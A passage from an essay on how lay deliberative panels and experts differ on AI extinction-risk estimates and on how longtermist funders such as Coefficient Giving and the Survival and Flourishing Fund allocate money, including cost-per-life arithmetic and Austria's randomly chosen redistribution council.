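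Discussion may also favour familiar harms. Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to code 6,232 statements from another deliberative poll, held at 38 US colleges and universities in 2021. Groups in which people spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes. New ideas did not have this effect. The study can't show that the examples caused the change. If they did, a member who fears extinction is at a disadvantage in discussion, because they can't draw on personal experience as someone who has lost a job to software can.

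None of these experiments tested how deliberation changes people's estimates of an extreme and unlikely disaster. Participants answered questions about policies, most of which were much easier to imagine.

### Why the answers differ

Framing is the best-supported explanation for the gap between lay and expert estimates. A change in format altered public estimates of extinction by a factor of more than half a million, while the public and the experts in the tournament differed by a factor of only 1.5 on extinction from AI. The two recent expert studies show that the definition of a catastrophe also matters. Before attributing a gap to what experts know or what the public values, one needs to check that both groups answered in the same format.

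Information about how fast AI is improving also matters. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median member of the public expected this by 2037. The experts thought a global AI catastrophe this century was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Two people who disagree only about the speed of progress could therefore give very different estimates of the danger. A briefing could reduce this difference, although experts can underestimate the speed of progress too. Before the survey closed, one model had already scored close to what experts had forecast for the end of the year.

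Values better explain why lay panels and experts have different priorities than why they make different forecasts, because values should not affect an honest estimate of probability. The moral weight someone gives to people who do not yet exist matters most when the danger is extinction.

The choice of witnesses can also change estimates. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes at the Harvard book talk in March 2026, then took questions and counterarguments from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described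 experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers, the study had no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, newcomers' views changed the most, and a lay panel consists mostly of newcomers. A sceptical speaker might have shifted their views in the opposite direction.

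Experts are also a self-selected group. Only 163 of the 826 people whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through referrals completed their survey, and the team found others partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. They accept that volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. People who specialise in a particular danger may also have chosen it because it worried them. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a prominent cause. The average specialist is therefore not a neutral standard against which to judge the public, although this does not make the experts' estimates wrong, since people may join a movement because its arguments convinced them.

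The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between the accuracy of tournament participants' near-term forecasts and how likely they thought existential disasters were, so their track records do not show whose estimates of these risks to trust. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. An organiser who invites only AI experts or only superforecasters to brief a lay panel is choosing which estimate the members hear.

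## How lay panels and longtermist funders differ on priorities

No longtermist funder appears to have let a panel of randomly chosen people decide how to split its money between AI, pandemics and other dangers, though some funders have paid for public consultations on AI. So nobody has tested the prediction that such a panel would cut spending on existential risk. The closest evidence on lay priorities, which is still only loosely related, comes from a council of Austrians who gave away an heiress's millions and from experiments on how bad people think human extinction would be.

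### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives its latest figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its website.

| Funder and area | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
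| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all areas | $34.3 million | $63.6 million in its main round |

Coefficient Giving's own figure for its AI funding in 2025 is slightly below the outside estimate of $400 million and more than five times what it gave to biosecurity. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI. Cremer and Kemp counted a total of $196 million in its AI grants up to December 2021.

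Coefficient Giving, the biggest longtermist funder, also spends heavily on people alive today. It raised its 2026 support for the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, according to EA Funds, which runs funds for donors in the effective altruism movement. GiveWell looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives, mostly through health programmes in poor countries. Coefficient Giving may therefore spend about as much on these charities in 2026 as on AI safety, although it calls the increase a one-off.

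The Survival and Flourishing Fund concentrates more on AI. In 2025 it gave about $29 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and the rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and forecasting. In 2026 it planned separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach groups that its earlier rounds might have missed. Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 main round, so the two funders are not fully independent of each other.

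The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. EA Funds is now replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where these overlap with AI. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them. A small budget for nuclear risk is therefore weak evidence that the fund's managers think nuclear war is unlikely.

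#### The stated reasons

Coefficient Giving argues for spending more on AI largely on grounds of urgency. Many experts now think transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, could arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to grow before the money arrives, because hiring takes time. Neither reason depends on the interests of people who will live thousands of years from now.

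In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger recalls that he himself once doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He changed his mind as AI kept improving faster than he expected. According to the letter, the organisation has traditionally tried to divide its budget so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in every area, moving money to wherever it would do more. Berger now wants less attention to these marginal comparisons and more to ambitious projects that need years of preparation. In March he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but it is now on course to almost triple.

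A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A citizens' assembly that meets over several months could not decide that quickly, but it could set each area's share of the budget for the coming year and leave individual grants to the staff.

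### Twelve evaluators and a donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already shares some decision-making power. In 2025 it used 12 evaluators, six on a main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. Each evaluator estimated how much good successive amounts of money would do if given to each applicant, and revised the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn stated how much he valued deferring to each evaluator. Software combined these inputs into a set of grants, and Tallinn could make final adjustments.

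The organisers choose the evaluators, who are mostly specialists. Nine let the fund name them, and three stayed anonymous. The named evaluators include Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard book talk.

The grants suggest that the choice of evaluators matters a great deal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI, received about $1.6 million, of which the freedom track recommended $1,561,000, the main track $46,000 and the fairness track nothing. The fairness track recommended all $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation. These figures overstate the disagreement if evaluators held back because another track was already supporting an applicant. Still, if groups of specialists can differ this much over funding, lay people might differ from them even more.

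Tallinn could add a track of members chosen by lottery without changing the rest of the procedure. He could also give it as little weight as he liked, which would make it a fairly low-risk experiment but would do little to address the objection that donors have the final word.

#### Donors who pay for public input

Longtermist funders have helped pay for some of the public consultation described so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a grant of $300,000 to the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 and two of $500,000 each in 2024, one of them for a project on global representation. The Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) records a further $150,000 for the group's Alignment Assemblies, the programme that included the OpenAI exercise.

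The 2023 survey results don't suggest that these donors were buying public support for their own fears, since misuse ranked above advanced AI and governance ranked above both. The grants do show that some people who worry about existential risk want the public to influence AI companies, though they have been slower to give the public a say in their own giving.

### What is a one-in-a-million reduction worth?

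A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive today saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives in expectation. If a $100 million grant achieves that reduction, it costs $12,500 per life saved, without counting anyone not yet born.

Whether $12,500 is cheap depends on what else the money could do. US government agencies typically consider it worth $10 million or more to prevent one death, but the best health charities in poor countries are often estimated to save a life for around $5,000. A donor who counts only people alive today would do better to buy malaria nets, unless the grant reduced the risk by at least 2.5 in a million.

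Counting future people changes the sum. The table adds them in three ways, using a rough figure of 12 billion births over the next century and the estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people that Cremer and Kemp cite.

| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| The living and 12 billion people born in the next century | 20,000 | $5,000 |
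| The living and 10<sup>16</sup> future people, each counting a millionth as much | 18,000 (weighted) | $5,600 |
| The living and 10<sup>16</sup> future people, all counting equally | 10 billion | 1 cent |

The grant matches the health charities if the calculation includes only a century of births, and beats them by a factor of 500,000 if it includes 10<sup>16</sup> people. With that many people, even someone who values a future person a millionth as much as a living one should give the future more weight in this calculation than everyone now alive.

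The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest number here because nobody can measure it. If the grant reduced the risk by only one in a billion, it would save eight living people at $12.5 million each, which is terrible value for a charity. Yet with 10<sup>16</sup> future people counting equally, the cost would still be only $10 a life. Longtermists can take comfort that a thousandfold error doesn't change the conclusion, but critics can see this as a warning, since hardly any evidence about the grant could change it either.

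The estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people also depends on humanity surviving every other danger. If later dangers carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each century, humanity would last another 1,000 centuries on average. At 12 billion births a century, that makes 12 trillion future people rather than 10,000 trillion. The cost per life rises from 1 cent to about $8, which is still far less than the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. So the more important disagreement is over whether possible people count in this way at all.

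#### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risk. This analysis counts the benefits to a country's present citizens, so their argument doesn't depend on longtermism.

Suppose a $100 million grant lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by one in a million. The country has about 340 million people, so the grant saves 340 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $3.4 billion, or 34 times the cost, without counting people in other countries or future generations.

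Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future people implies that governments should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to the present generation, which voters would not accept and a democratic government should not impose. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would be acceptable to the public and would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They would also let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. A lay panel could help establish that amount.

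This is a good argument about governments, but it applies less well to a donor who could save lives abroad for $5,000 each. A panel advising the US Treasury would compare the grant with spending on safer roads, while a panel advising Coefficient Giving would compare it with malaria nets. The same people, with the same values and briefing, could reasonably approve the grant when advising the Treasury and reject it when advising Coefficient Giving.

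This applies only if the grant works. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are much higher than one in a million, but they give little indication of how far $100 million would lower it. If the risk is 5%, a one-in-a-million reduction removes one part in 50,000 of it. A badly chosen grant might not achieve even that small reduction, and could make matters worse by helping AI companies build more powerful systems.

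### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a moral assumption behind the largest numbers in the table in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

- no catastrophe;
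- a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's people;
- a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Participants in one study compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can agree that the third is the worst, so participants were asked whether the difference in badness is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater, because extinction also destroys the whole of humanity's future. Only about a quarter of the public participants agreed with him in the basic version of the question, while the great majority did in a separate sample of people working to reduce existential risk.

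The public's answer is consistent with counting only deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the other 1.6 billion, so by that measure the first is four times as bad. The second is worse only if the loss of future generations also matters.

People's answers depended heavily on what the researchers drew their attention to. Nearly half thought extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and a similar share did when the species was zebras instead of humans. About half did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. The share rose to about three-quarters when survival would lead to a much better world than today's.

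Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about the future unless prompted. If so, a briefing might close part of the gap between the public and longtermists. But a quarter of participants still didn't see extinction as uniquely bad when the alternative was a utopia, and a briefing that promised utopia would not be neutral. Cremer and Kemp also see some overlap between the public's intuitions and the specialists' arguments, but stress that it depends heavily on framing.

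The participants answered a survey and did not deliberate. They thought that extinction should be prevented, so the experiments don't suggest that the public would abolish spending on existential risk. A panel that shared their initial view might prioritize guarding against disasters that kill many millions but leave survivors, such as a severe pandemic, over guarding against dangers that stand out mainly because nobody would survive.

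Some evidence suggests that lay panels think about later generations without prompting from philosophers. British participants who discussed solar geoengineering adopted six principles, one of which was to put the public good and future generations first. But they probably had their grandchildren's climate in mind more than 10<sup>16</sup> future people, and people can adopt a principle without giving anything up.

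### The Austrians who gave away 25 million euros

In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress who campaigns for taxes on wealth, let other people decide what to do with €25 million of her inheritance. Her team sent invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen residents of Austria aged 16 or over, and selected 50 of those who responded so that the group would reflect the population. They called it the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung, or "good council for redistribution". (*Guter Rat* also means "good advice".)

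The council met in Salzburg over six weekends between March and June. Members heard from experts, discussed the options with facilitators and received €1,200 for each weekend. Engelhorn gave up any veto, but there were a few rules. For example, the money could not go to political parties, profit-making businesses or the members themselves.

The members divided the money among 77 organisations, in grants of €40,000 to €1.6 million. The largest went to a nature conservation association. Other recipients included a charity for homeless people, the Catholic aid organisation Caritas, and think tanks and campaign groups concerned with inequality. The grants focused mainly on social needs, the environment and a fairer distribution of wealth.

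This is weak evidence for the prediction that a public fund would drift towards familiar causes, because Engelhorn had presented the project as a response to inequality and the members spent much of their time learning about wealth. Nobody asked them to compare homelessness with an engineered pandemic. The council belongs with the panels that never considered catastrophic risk, although its members were freer than most to bring it up.

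The €25 million process is better evidence that a group chosen by lottery can agree on how to give away a large sum, on time and without the donor stepping in. Spreading money thinly, which committees might do to keep everyone happy, isn't peculiar to lay people. The group's 77 grants averaged about €325,000 each. By the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $386,000 each.

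A bigger difference may be in attitudes to failure. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and hopes a few great successes will make up for the rest. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new organisation working on AI alignment. Council members who have to explain their choices to neighbours may prefer to fund a homeless shelter that will certainly open. If this guess is right, a lay panel could share a funder's fears about AI and still choose very different grants.

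### Should the public have a say?

Cremer and Kemp object to the values they think underlie the study of existential risk. They say the most influential approach combines three beliefs: that more advanced, "posthuman" ways of living could be far better than ours, that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing in the universe, and that the long-run future matters overwhelmingly. Each is a minority view. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men.

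Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is risky for a whole field to rely on one that few people hold, especially when its conclusions affect everybody. In their view, experts may reject the public's moral intuitions, but they first need to find out what these are and then need strong arguments for rejecting them. Cremer and Kemp want surveys to identify these intuitions and, ideally, deliberation as well.

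Hélène Landemore defines an "elite" as people with decision-making power whom a random draw would be unlikely to produce. The fund's 12 evaluators fit this definition. So does any team of surgeons, and few patients would want their surgeons chosen by lottery. The comparison supports the funders' use of selected evaluators on questions such as which laboratory can best detect a new virus, but not on how much a possible person in the year 3000 matters, because nobody has the equivalent of surgical training in that.

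Donors can also reply that the money is theirs. Most people don't think that someone who gives to a cathedral or an animal sanctuary should have to consult the public first. This reply is weaker when a donor pays for much of a field that advises governments, as Coefficient Giving does in AI safety. But Cremer and Kemp's complaint about values also fits some of today's spending poorly, because a grant to stop AI from killing people in the next ten years can be justified without appealing to a posthuman future.

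#### Testing a funder's views on a citizens' assembly

In an online discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper, one participant suggested that Open Philanthropy's staff could brief a citizens' assembly, which would then allocate the funder's spending on existential risk. If longtermist arguments are strong enough to support unusual conclusions, they ought to persuade a random group of people. If the group isn't persuaded, the funder should ask whether the fault lies with the people, the explanation or the arguments.

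A critic in the same discussion liked the idea of a global assembly but objected to spending this money on it, because of the good the money would otherwise do. He expected an assembly to give less to the funder's existing priorities, and pointed out that the median person in the world is religious and nationalist. The first participant answered that none of this obviously affects which existential risks someone considers most serious. The funder also cannot judge an assembly by whether it reproduces the present budget, since that assumes the budget is right.

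They also disagreed about whether setting the assembly's aim in advance is undemocratic. Every panel needs a question, but here the choice of question would determine what the result meant. An assembly that had to spend a fixed sum on existential risk could show how lay people rank AI against pandemics, but not whether they would rather spend the money on cancer care. An assembly with a free choice could show both, but it might direct all the money outside the funder's field.

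If only the funder's staff briefed the panel, its agreement with the funder would be weak evidence, since the Harvard book talk moved newcomers towards its speaker's view in under an evening. In a fairer test, critics of longtermism and people who run health charities would also brief the panel, and members would draw up a provisional budget before and after hearing the arguments about future generations. The difference between the two budgets would show how much those arguments influenced them.

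The objection about cost is easy to answer. The assembly could propose a budget that the funder would publish and respond to but not have to follow. Or the funder could hand the assembly 1% of its AI money for 2026, about $10 million, the same amount it gave the mathematicians' institute after 12 days.

#### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Some longtermists want to use sortition for a different purpose, to represent people not yet born. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill point out that future people can't vote, lobby or sue, while politicians have strong reasons to look no further than the next election. They propose government research bodies that study the long term and official assessments of how new laws would affect future generations. They also propose "futures assemblies", whose randomly chosen members would represent those generations,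 and in time a legislative chamber with the same task.

Random selection suits the job of representing future people in one respect, because members don't have to seek re-election or repay donors. But nobody can check whether they do it well. Unborn people can't complain, and they will presumably disagree with one another about as much as we do. Members who dislike nuclear power and members who want more of it can both claim that future generations would agree with them.

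A futures assembly would also answer a different question from the one Cremer and Kemp raise. Its members would be told to put future people first, so a vote for more spending on extinction risk would show how they understood their instructions. An organiser who wanted to find out how much weight the public gives to future people would have to let members decide that the living come first.
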